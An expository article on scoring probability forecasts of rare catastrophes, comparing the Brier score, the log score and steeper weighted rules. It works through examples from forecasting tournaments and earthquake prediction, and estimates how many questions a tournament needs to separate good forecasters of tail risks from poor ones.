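# Scoring and Training Forecasters of Rare Catastrophes

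## What does it mean to score a forecast of something that almost never happens?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services have issued these forecasts for decades, and researchers and governments now collect them for wars, elections and epidemics. The hardest cases are events that are very unlikely in any one year but would do enormous harm, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. A planner deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know whether the chance is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Probabilities below about 1 per cent are called tail probabilities, as is the chance that a quantity, such as a death toll, takes an extreme value.

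A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number of points or a penalty. Researchers use scoring rules to find out whose forecasts deserve trust and to give people a reason to report their probabilities honestly. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers also use them to fit models, by searching for the settings that give the best average score on past data. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review this second use in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

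### Questions, outcomes and calibration

Nobody can score a vague claim. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*, and a forecaster who looks wrong can always reply that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A question that can be scored therefore fixes the event and the deadline in advance. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives an example from a US government contest, which asked whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Such a question resolves when the facts settle its answer, and the organisers can then score every forecast on it. But people can disagree about whether the event happened. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) mention in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in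 Geopolitical Forecasting* that analysts in 2023 were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities.

A question resolves to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.3 matches neither value, so people usually judge forecasts in groups. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it snows on about 90 per cent of the days for which she gave a 90 per cent chance of snow.

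*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, includes an early check of this kind. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often it rained in each group. It rained only half the time when the forecast was 80 per cent or more, and 7 per cent of the time when it was below 20 per cent. This check is useful for rain, but its lowest group combines forecasts of 1 in 1,000 with forecasts of 1 in 6, which a check on catastrophe forecasts most needs to tell apart.

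A single event doesn't give us a group of outcomes to count. Suppose Ana gives a 1 per cent chance to a coup in some country this year and Ben gives 10 per cent. If there is no coup, the evidence favours Ana by only 1.1 to 1, because she gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and Ben gave it 90 per cent. If there is a coup, the evidence favours Ben by ten to one, but Ana may still have been right, because events with a 1 per cent chance happen one time in a hundred. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes the same point about medicine: a doctor sees whether a patient fell ill but never the patient's true risk. Doctors can at least average over many similar patients.

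### The Brier score and the log score

Two scoring rules dominate in practice. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. For a forecaster who said 10 per cent, the Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. The log score is ln 0.1 = −2.30 if the event happens and ln 0.9 = −0.11 if it does not.

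| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, event does not happen | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 10 per cent | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Ana's Brier score is about 0.01 better than Ben's if there is no coup, which both expect. If there is a coup, her Brier score is 0.17 worse than his and her log score is 2.3 worse.

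The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens. The forecaster then gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, observe that a forecaster can recover from this mistake under the Brier score but never under the log score. Because the two rules treat small probabilities so differently, the choice between them matters a good deal for catastrophes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score.

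Published Brier scores use one of two scales. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and some researchers still use it. For a yes-or-no question, it gives exactly double the score in the table.

### Why the formula has to be proper

It is easy to invent a scoring rule that seems fair but doesn't work. The simplest rule would give a point for each correct yes-or-no guess and take one away for each wrong guess. *Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding's teaching notes, points out that someone who knows that some events have a 60 per cent chance would make the same guesses as someone who thinks they are sure to happen, so the scores would not show the difference in skill. The problem is worse with rare catastrophes, because everybody guesses "no" every time.

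A linear score, the obvious fix, can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. It asks for a probability and awards points equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a friend who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70 per cent, cloudy with 20 and rainy with 10. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 points if she reports those numbers, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

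The same thing happens on any yes-or-no question. The expected linear score is a straight line in the reported probability, so forecasters maximise it by reporting 1 if they believe the event is more likely than not, and 0 if they believe the opposite. A forecaster who believes that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance would expect 0.9802 points for saying so and 0.99 for reporting 0, so a linear score would encourage them to withhold the estimate the organiser wanted.

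A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than your true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The difference matters because even a rule that gives every forecast a score of zero is proper, since lying doesn't improve the score.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q and reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

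q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. The honest report also has the best expected log score, which is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression in p is zero only at p = q, where it reaches its maximum.

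In the Brier result, (p − q)² is how much worse, on average, a forecast of p scores than a forecast of the true probability, q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the average penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives. It is 0.25 for events with a true probability of 50 per cent and 0.0099 for events with a true probability of 1 per cent, so a perfect forecaster of coin tosses looks about 25 times worse than a perfect forecaster of rare disasters.

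A forecaster who says "never" to every one of those 1 per cent events will average a Brier score of 0.01, almost the same as the flawless forecaster's 0.0099. A tiny Brier score on rare events mostly reflects their rarity. Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across sets of cases with different underlying risks, and against reading a low score as proof of good calibration.

Properness is also a limited guarantee. It makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster who cares only about the expected score, but one who wants to win a prize or influence a policy may have other reasons to misstate the probability. There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Since every real forecaster is imperfect, the organiser has to decide which errors matter most when choosing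 a rule.

### From rain to world politics

Before the theory was developed, Brier complained that weather forecasters under an arbitrary scoring system would start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will be. He wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. Forecasting 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42. Ten forecasts were enough to show a difference of that size because rain is common.

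The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score soon after. In *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952, reprinted 1992), originally a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, he suggested it as a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and connected it with information theory. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of properness in general to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

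Psychologists later used the scores to judge forecasts of world politics. In a forecasting tournament, many people, teams or algorithms give probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers rank them by accuracy once the questions resolve. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. It funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of events of the kind intelligence analysts deal with, from clashes at sea to changes of leadership, and scored their forecasts with the Brier rule. The questions typically resolved within 12 months. One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world and won every year.

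Each year the project put the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters together in elite teams. These were the first superforecasters, a term that now means people picked for an outstanding record on short-range forecasting questions. Some experts had predicted that these forecasters would turn out to have been lucky and would slip back towards the average. Tetlock and colleagues report that they did not slip back from one year to the next, which is good evidence of real skill. But that evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year, many of which could easily have gone either way.

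### What is different about catastrophes

Forecasts of catastrophes are much harder to score than forecasts of rain or elections, partly because there are few past cases, or none. "History only unfolds once", as Mellers and colleagues put it, and they list nuclear war, bioterrorism and pandemics among the events for which forecasters have too few observations to build good models. A tournament also includes too few such events for anyone to distinguish a careful forecast of 1 per cent from a careless one.

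An organiser can offer a few thousand dollars for accuracy, but the forecaster may care far more about preventing the disaster than about the money, and may believe that giving a higher number would help prevent it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect some people who see the threats as imminent to overstate the risks on purpose and insist that the inflated numbers are their true beliefs.

Finally, the answer may not be known for decades, or ever. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to record it. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large tournament on threats to human survival in 2022, plans to compare accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050.

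## Why do the Brier and log scores disagree about small probabilities?

Under either rule, a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected score by stating it. The rules differ in how heavily they penalise errors, and anyone who estimates the probability of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is almost certainly wrong to some degree. An organiser who wants to rank these forecasters has to know how much each rule penalises each kind of error.

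### The cost of an error

The expected loss of a forecast is how much worse it scores, on average, than the true probability would. For the Brier score it is (p − q)², where p is the stated probability and q the true one, as the proof of properness showed. To get the log version, take the expected score of the truth, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and subtract the expected score of the forecast, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This leaves

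q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Brier loss depends on the difference between the two probabilities. For rare events, the log loss depends heavily on their ratio.

Suppose the true chance of a pandemic next year is 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent. This error raises the expected Brier loss by 0.009² = 0.000081. It raises the expected log loss by 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), which is 0.023 − 0.009, or about 0.014.

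The log loss is over 170 times as large, but that ratio alone is uninformative. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, as Neyman notes, so an organiser could make Brier losses as large as they like. Comparing this error with another under the same rule is more useful. The Brier score penalises calling a 1 per cent risk 0.1 per cent as much as giving a fair coin a 50.9 per cent chance of heads, whereas the log score penalises it as much as giving the coin a 58.3 per cent chance.

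The two scores disagree more as events get rarer. Suppose a forecaster's probability p is always k times the true probability q. The Brier loss is (k − 1)²q². When p and q are both small, ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is very close to p − q, so the log loss is about q(k − 1 − ln k). If the true probability falls tenfold, the loss from the same relative error falls a hundredfold under the Brier score but only tenfold under the log score.

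| True probability | Brier loss, tenfold underestimate | Brier loss, tenfold overestimate | Log loss, tenfold underestimate | Log loss, tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.000081 | 0.0081 | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.00000081 | 0.000081 | 0.0014 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.0000000081 | 0.00000081 | 0.00014 | 0.00067 |

The disagreement matters in any tournament that mixes rare events with ordinary ones. A forecaster who says 0.01 per cent whenever the true probability is 0.1 per cent would have to make that mistake on about 3,000 questions to lose as much under the Brier score as a rival who says 55 per cent for a single coin toss. Under the log score, four questions would be enough. If the organiser averages Brier scores over all the questions, skill at forecasting rare events will have almost no effect on the final ranking.

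### When a forecast of zero wins

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score altogether. The argument rests on an example in which an event has a true probability of 1/10, one forecaster always says 0, and another always says 1/4. Their expected losses exceed that of a forecaster who says 1/10 by 0.01 and 0.0225 respectively, so the forecaster who says 0 gets the better Brier score. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, whereas 1/4 is a "lowish" probability for an event that is in fact unlikely.

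The same happens with rarer events. If the true probability is 1/1000, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1/400, which Jewson considers a reasonably good attempt at a very small number. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) give the general version in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*: if the true probability is below one half, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above every forecast that is more than twice the true probability. They used a true probability of 0.001 because it was comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009. At that probability, a forecast of 0.21 per cent has a worse expected Brier score than a forecast that an earthquake is impossible.

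Jewson proposes replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, the probability of the whole record of outcomes, calculated from the forecaster's probabilities. This is equivalent to using the log score, because the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of the forecaster's log scores. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 has a likelihood of zero if it happens even once.

Jewson goes too far in concluding that the likelihood favours the non-zero forecast in every sample. Until the event happens, a forecast of zero has given a probability of 1 to everything observed, which is the highest possible likelihood. If the true probability is 1/1000 and there are 100 observations, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the event never happens and the log score also ranks the forecast of zero first. The log score's advantage over the Brier score here holds only on average, and with rare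 events it can take a great many observations to appear.

The Brier score is still strictly proper, so it doesn't encourage forecasters to say zero if they believe something else and are free to say it. Jewson's worry that it will "over-encourage" predictions of zero is more reasonable when forecasters can't state exactly what they believe. Suppose a website accepts only whole percentages and a forecaster believes that the chance of a coup is 0.4 per cent. She should round down to 0 under the Brier score and up to 1 per cent under the log score. Something similar happens when a statistician has to choose between two models that are both wrong.

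Jewson admits that the case against the Brier score can't be proved mathematically and rests on intuition about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. But which one is worse depends on how people will use the forecast.

### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

Suppose a government can prevent all the damage from a certain disaster by buying protection that costs a fraction c of that damage. If the disaster's true probability is q, the average loss without protection is a fraction q of the damage, so the government should buy protection when q is greater than c. It doesn't know q, so it uses c as a threshold and buys when the forecast p is greater than c.

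In the earlier example, the true probability is 0.1 per cent and the forecasts are 0 and 0.25 per cent. The forecast of 0 misleads governments with thresholds between 0 and 0.1 per cent, which ought to buy but would not. The forecast of 0.25 per cent misleads governments with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25 per cent, which would waste money by buying. The second range is 1.5 times as wide as the first, so 0 is the less harmful forecast if all thresholds are equally common.

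A forecast causes a wrong decision only when c lies between p and q, and the loss from that mistake is the difference between c and q. Plotted against c, these losses form a triangle that rises from zero at c = q to |p − q| at c = p, so its area is half of (p − q)². The Brier loss is therefore twice the total loss from the wrong decisions that a forecast would cause among governments whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

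Other proper rules come from giving some thresholds more weight than others. A weight function, w(t), sets how much each threshold t counts. Merkle and Steyvers give the formulas in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, drawing on earlier statistical work. If the event happens, the penalty for a forecast p is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from p to 1. If it doesn't, the penalty is the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to p. The rule is proper if the weights are never negative and these integrals are finite, and it is strictly proper if, in addition, no range of thresholds has zero weight.

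The Brier score gives every threshold c the same weight, while the log score gives it a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). The log weight is 4 at a threshold of 50 per cent and about 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. In total, the log score gives about as much weight to thresholds between 0.1 and 1 per cent as to thresholds between 10 and 50 per cent. The Brier score gives the higher range 44 times as much weight as the lower.

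The log score's weights seem much closer to what planners need for catastrophes. The damage from a nuclear war or a severe pandemic is so large that many precautions would cost less than a hundredth or a thousandth of it, and these are worth taking at probabilities well below 1 per cent. Few decisions about such risks depend on whether the chance is above or below 40 per cent. Serafini and colleagues similarly suggest that the log score may be the right choice for earthquake alarms that go off when the probability crosses a threshold, because overconfidence could lead to deaths. They suggest that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous.

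Real protection is rarely complete, and governments can choose how much to buy. A government that knows its threshold exactly also doesn't need an average over other users' thresholds. Jewson sets that case aside and considers only users who can't specify their decisions in advance. But someone still has to decide which thresholds matter for those users, and the intuition that 0 is a terrible forecast when the true probability is 1/1000 amounts to believing that very low thresholds matter a lot.

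### Does the log score punish underestimates more?

The log score penalises underestimates more than overestimates of the same absolute size, which is why people often call it the cautious choice for catastrophes. If the true probability is 1 per cent, forecasts of 0.1 per cent and 1.9 per cent are each wrong by 0.9 percentage points and have the same expected Brier loss. Compared with forecasting 1 per cent, the underestimate adds 0.014 to the expected log loss, more than five times the 0.0026 that the overestimate adds.

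Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves more generally that when two yes-or-no forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score favours the one closer to 50 per cent, which for a rare event is the overestimate. A third proper rule, the spherical score, favours the more confident forecast. Machete therefore suggests the log score for droughts in the UK, because water companies might be too relaxed about water use if forecasters understated the risk. He suggests the spherical score for extreme inflation, because an exaggerated forecast could set off panic buying.

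But equal absolute errors are a strange way to compare forecasts of rare events, because a forecaster can overstate a 1 per cent risk by 99 percentage points but understate it by only one. People who disagree about catastrophes usually differ by a factor, as when one says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000. For errors by a fixed factor, the log score penalises overestimates more than underestimates. If the true probability is q and the forecast is kq, the loss is about q(k − 1 − ln k), which is 6.7q for a tenfold overestimate and 1.4q for a tenfold underestimate. A forecaster would have to understate a small risk by a factor of more than 2,000 to lose as much as one who overstates it tenfold.

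Both scores penalize a tenfold overestimate of a small risk more than a tenfold underestimate, and the decision model explains why. If a forecaster overstates the risk tenfold, a government may spend up to 10q on protection worth only q, wasting 9q. If the forecaster understates it, the government may fail to buy the protection, but it loses at most q on average, because that is all the protection was worth. The log score gives extra weight to low thresholds, which narrows the gap between the two errors but doesn't close it. The gap is far wider under the Brier score, which penalizes a tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate.

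I suspect people believe the log score is harsher on underestimates because they look at scores after a disaster. If the event happens, someone who said 0.1 per cent gets a log score 2.3 points worse than someone who said 1 per cent, which is a heavy penalty. But if the true probability is 1 per cent, the person who said 0.1 per cent scores slightly better the other 99 times in a hundred, and these small gains cancel part of the loss. The log score becomes harsher on underestimates only for forecasts extremely close to zero, where the loss grows without limit.

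### Rules with steeper weights

An organiser who wants to penalise underestimates more heavily can choose a steeper weight function. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses weights of the form t^(−α), where a larger α puts more weight near zero. The expected loss is the integral of (t − q)t^(−α) from q to p. If the forecast is off by a fixed factor, this loss is proportional to q^(2 − α).

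Setting α to 0 gives squared error, apart from a factor of two. Setting it to 1 gives a weight of 1/t, which is almost the same as the log score's 1/(t(1 − t)) when t is small. Setting it to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A tenfold error then receives the same penalty whether the true probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

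| α | Familiar equivalent | Loss for a tenfold underestimate | Loss for a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the Brier loss | 0.405q² | 40.5q² |
| 1 | Log loss, for small probabilities | 1.40q | 6.70q |
| 1.5 | None | 2.96√q | 2.96√q |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |

An overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor receive equal penalties when α is 1.5. Below that, the overestimate receives the larger penalty, and above it the underestimate does. Parulekar and Liu recommend 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods and 3 to 6 for a "catastrophic-risk audit", where users will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. At α = 3, the score penalizes a tenfold underestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold overestimate, the reverse of the Brier score.

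In their experiments, the choice of α changed which method scored better. They compared methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in response to random inputs, where the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method was less biased than the best existing one, which tended to overestimate. With α at 1.5, the new method scored clearly better on two of the three models and about the same on the third. With α at 2, the method that overestimated scored better.

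Parulekar and Liu could use such steep weights because they had good estimates of the true probabilities, which tournament organisers lack. Earlier researchers had run each model on more than four billion random inputs and counted how often the event occurred, so an estimate of one in a million could be compared directly with the measured frequency. A tournament records only whether each event happened, and steep weights work badly with such data. The Itakura–Saito loss corresponds to a penalty of ln p if the event doesn't happen and ln p + 1/p if it does. Saying one in a billion instead of one in a thousand lowers a forecaster's penalty by almost 14 points each time the event doesn't happen, but raises it by about a billion points if it does. The rule is still proper, so a forecaster who believes the probability is one in a thousand should expect a much worse score from saying one in a billion.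 But if none of the disasters in a tournament occur, the forecaster who gives the lowest probabilities wins by a wide margin.

Any attempt to protect against underestimates by making the weights steeper has the problem that the extra penalty applies only if the rare event happens. The log score has a milder form of the same weakness. When the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand gains only about 0.001 points.

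### Do the rankings really change?

This disagreement would matter little in practice if most proper rules ranked real forecasters in the same order. Merkle and Steyvers report that earlier researchers often concluded that they do, usually after comparing only the Brier, log and spherical scores. Merkle and Steyvers tested that conclusion on forecasts of world events that members of the public had made on a website. Most of the forecasts were about whether the status quo would change.

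In one comparison, ten people answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. Their rankings under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The person who came third under the Brier score came last under the log score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some of these were wrong. The person who came first under the log score came fourth under the Brier score, and four other people moved by four places. This shows that such reversals can happen on ordinary questions, but ten forecasters and 21 questions are weak evidence of how often they do.

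The second test compared the crowd's average forecast with the forecasts of 624 individuals. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83 per cent, and the log score gave a similar proportion. But under a rule that put most of its weight on low probabilities, the average beat only 333, or 53 per cent. The paper's explanation is that the average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but this led to some bad forecasts when something did. Individuals predicted change more often and so avoided some of the heaviest penalties.

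This second result is worrying for an organiser of a catastrophe tournament. Averaging many people's forecasts is a standard way to get a good one, and its advantage nearly vanished under a rule that mainly penalised missed surprises. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend that rule, which gives almost the same score to every forecast above about 70 per cent. They advise starting with how bad false alarms are relative to misses. In their data, the exact choice of rule made little difference to the rankings when the threshold implied by this comparison was between about 0.2 and 0.8. The choice mattered more at more extreme thresholds, and the thresholds for catastrophes are far below 0.2.

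### The argument over log scoring for existential risk

Karger and colleagues recommend the log score for tournaments on existential risks, the threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Their main reason is that it is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences in accuracy at low probabilities. The calculations above show that, under the Brier score, forecasters gain almost nothing from working out whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Neyman also recommends the log score to anyone who cares about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it gives experts a reason to think carefully before stating a tiny number.

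The log score may also be less affected by forecasters' attitudes to risk. If scores determine pay, a cautious person may adjust their forecasts to avoid a bad result, even under a proper rule. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found that in many situations such preferences affect the log score least of the three rules.

Some scholars go further and argue that the scoring rule should penalise underestimating an existential risk much more heavily than overestimating it, because underestimating is the much more serious error. Karger and colleagues disagree. They think that altered rules would confuse and frustrate forecasters, and that researchers should first give policy-makers unbiased forecasts and let them weigh the consequences afterwards. In their view, if policy-makers ignore every risk below 1 per cent, researchers should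 educate them rather than change the forecasts.

I think they are right about the forecasts but wrong to assume that proper rules are symmetrical and that skewed rules invite exaggeration. The Brier score is symmetrical only for equal absolute errors, and the log score isn't symmetrical even for those. A rule with weights of t^(−2) penalises an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor, and it still rewards people for reporting exactly what they believe. An organiser can therefore penalise underestimates more heavily without encouraging exaggeration. The better objection to such a rule is that, in practice, its scores depend almost entirely on a few rare events.

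The most common complaint about the log score is that it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. That forecaster ranks below someone who said 50 per cent to everything, even if the zero was a typing mistake. An organiser who fines forecasters according to their scores also cannot collect an infinite fine. Serafini and colleagues mention a related criticism from earthquake research, that a few observations can have too much influence on unbounded scores.

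Defenders reply that forecasters shouldn't assign zero probability to anything possible. Machete points to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. If something has never happened in 100 trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/102 on the next one, and the estimate never reaches zero however many trials pass without the event. This demand seems fair for existential risks. Someone who is certain that no engineered pandemic will occur this century claims more than anyone could know, and a tournament ought to discourage that.

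Yet a rule can do that without an infinite penalty. The simplest fix is clipping, which replaces any forecast below some limit with the limit before scoring, but forecasters then have no reason to distinguish between probabilities below it. Parulekar and Liu preserve that reason by adding a small constant, ε, to the weight function, making it (t + ε)^(−α). The rule stays strictly proper, and the penalty for a zero becomes finite. With α = 1 and ε set to one in a million, a forecaster who says 0.1 per cent would lose 5.9 points if the event happened. One who says 0 would lose 12.8 points but could recover from the loss.

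## How many forecasts does it take to tell a good tail forecaster from a bad one?

Telling a good forecaster of rare events from a bad one takes a very large number of questions. A proper scoring rule favours the better forecaster on average, but a tournament produces only one set of outcomes, and luck can easily outweigh skill. The number of questions needed depends on the size of the average gap between two forecasters' scores relative to how much that gap varies from question to question.

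### A worked example

Suppose every question in a tournament concerns an event with a true probability of 1 per cent, and the outcomes are independent. Clara says 1 per cent every time and Dan says 0.1 per cent. Clara outscores Dan by d₁ when an event happens and by d₀ when it doesn't, where d₀ is slightly negative because Dan's forecast was closer to zero. Because Clara states the true probability, her average lead per question is Dan's expected loss. Serafini and colleagues give the standard deviation of her lead on a single question as √(q(1 − q)) × (d₁ − d₀), where q is the true probability.

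| Clara's lead over Dan | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | 0.0179 | 2.303 |
| If it does not happen | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
| Average per question | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions for a two-standard-deviation lead | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |

Over n questions, Clara's expected lead grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The expected lead therefore reaches two standard deviations when n equals (2 × standard deviation ÷ average lead)², where both figures are for a single question. With that many questions, Clara would finish ahead about 98% of the time. An organiser who found ten independent questions of this kind each year would need more than a century to ask 1,100.

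Telling the forecasters apart takes more questions when the events are rarer. For a tenfold underestimate of a small probability q, the average Brier lead is 0.81q² and its standard deviation is about 1.8q√q, so the number of questions is about 20/q. For the log score, the average lead is about 1.4q and the standard deviation is about 2.3√q, which gives about 11/q. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, the organiser needs about 20,000 questions under the Brier score and 11,000 under the log score. However rare the events are, the organiser has to wait for about 20 catastrophes under the Brier score and 11 under the log score, and even 11 is far too many.

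Smaller errors take longer to detect. If Dan said 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1, the tournament would need about 6,300 questions under the Brier score and 5,100 under the log score. Exaggeration is much easier to detect. If Dan said 10 per cent, roughly 20 questions would be enough under the Brier score and 45 under the log score, because he would be predicting ten events in every hundred questions and they would not happen. A tournament can therefore reveal an alarmist fairly quickly, but a forecaster whose probabilities are far too low may keep a good record for decades.

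Real tournaments include far fewer than 1,000 questions about rare events. In 100 questions like Clara's and Dan's, there is a 37 per cent chance that no event happens, in which case Dan wins under either score. A single event would put Clara ahead. In 200 questions, one event is still enough for Clara to win under the log score, but she needs two under the Brier score. Dan's chance of winning therefore falls to 13 per cent under the log score but rises to 40 per cent under the Brier score, so the extra hundred questions make the Brier ranking slightly less reliable.

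### When questions have the same answer

These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of catastrophes. Suppose an organiser asks about a deadly epidemic in each of 50 countries. One pandemic could turn all 50 answers to yes. If the answers within each group of 50 always matched, 2,000 questions would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, and there would be a 67 per cent chance of seeing no event. Even if the correlation between any two answers in a group were only 0.1, the variance of Clara's lead would be 5.9 times as large, and the log score would need about 6,300 questions instead of 1,100.

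Correlation can also make a forecaster look skilful. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, examined a simple rule: after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predict another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. The rule predicted about 5 per cent of earthquakes, and a common statistical test put the probability of doing so well by chance below 1 in 1,000. But the test treated the timing of earthquakes as if it could be shuffled freely, when earthquakes actually cluster, and the rule relied only on that clustering.

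A few observations can also decide a comparison between two models. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) compares a neural network with a simpler model on weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia. The network was 3.4 per cent better, but the whole advantage came from one week in one map cell, out of 4,420 such cell-weeks. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7 per cent worse.

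The same study shows that a handful of events can be enough to expose a very large underestimate. ETAS, a standard aftershock model, implied an expected 0.72 cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes in the test period, but there were six. A shortfall that large would be very unlikely by chance, and a later blind test on data from 2024 to September 2026 also rejected forecasts of this type. The record was long enough to reveal the error because the model was wrong by a factor of eight about something that happened six times in under three years, and no comparable record exists for nuclear war.

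### What earthquake forecasters learned

Seismologists have thought about this problem more than most, because they regularly have to compare forecasts of very unlikely events. In the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international research network, researchers divide a region into small bins, use competing models to forecast the expected number of earthquakes in each, and then score the models against what happens.

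Serafini and colleagues worked out how often such an experiment would identify the better of two forecasts. They imagined 10,000 independent bins, with one forecast giving each bin a 0.1 per cent chance of an earthquake and the other giving it a third of that. The higher forecast implies about ten bins with earthquakes and the lower about three. They calculated a confidence interval for the expected difference in scores and declared no preference if it included zero. Under the Brier score, the higher forecast won only if more than 12 bins had earthquakes, and the lower one only if fewer than two did.

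"No preference" was by far the most common result. When the true probability was 0.1 per cent, the method returned no preference 79 per cent of the time under the Brier score and 70 per cent under the log score. It chose the right forecast 21 and 30 per cent of the time respectively, and almost never chose the wrong one. When the lower forecast was true, it returned no preference about 85 per cent of the time under both scores. An ordinary league table would have ranked one forecast first every time. Organisers can and should do this calculation before they collect any data, to check whether the planned experiment has a realistic chance of separating the forecasts.

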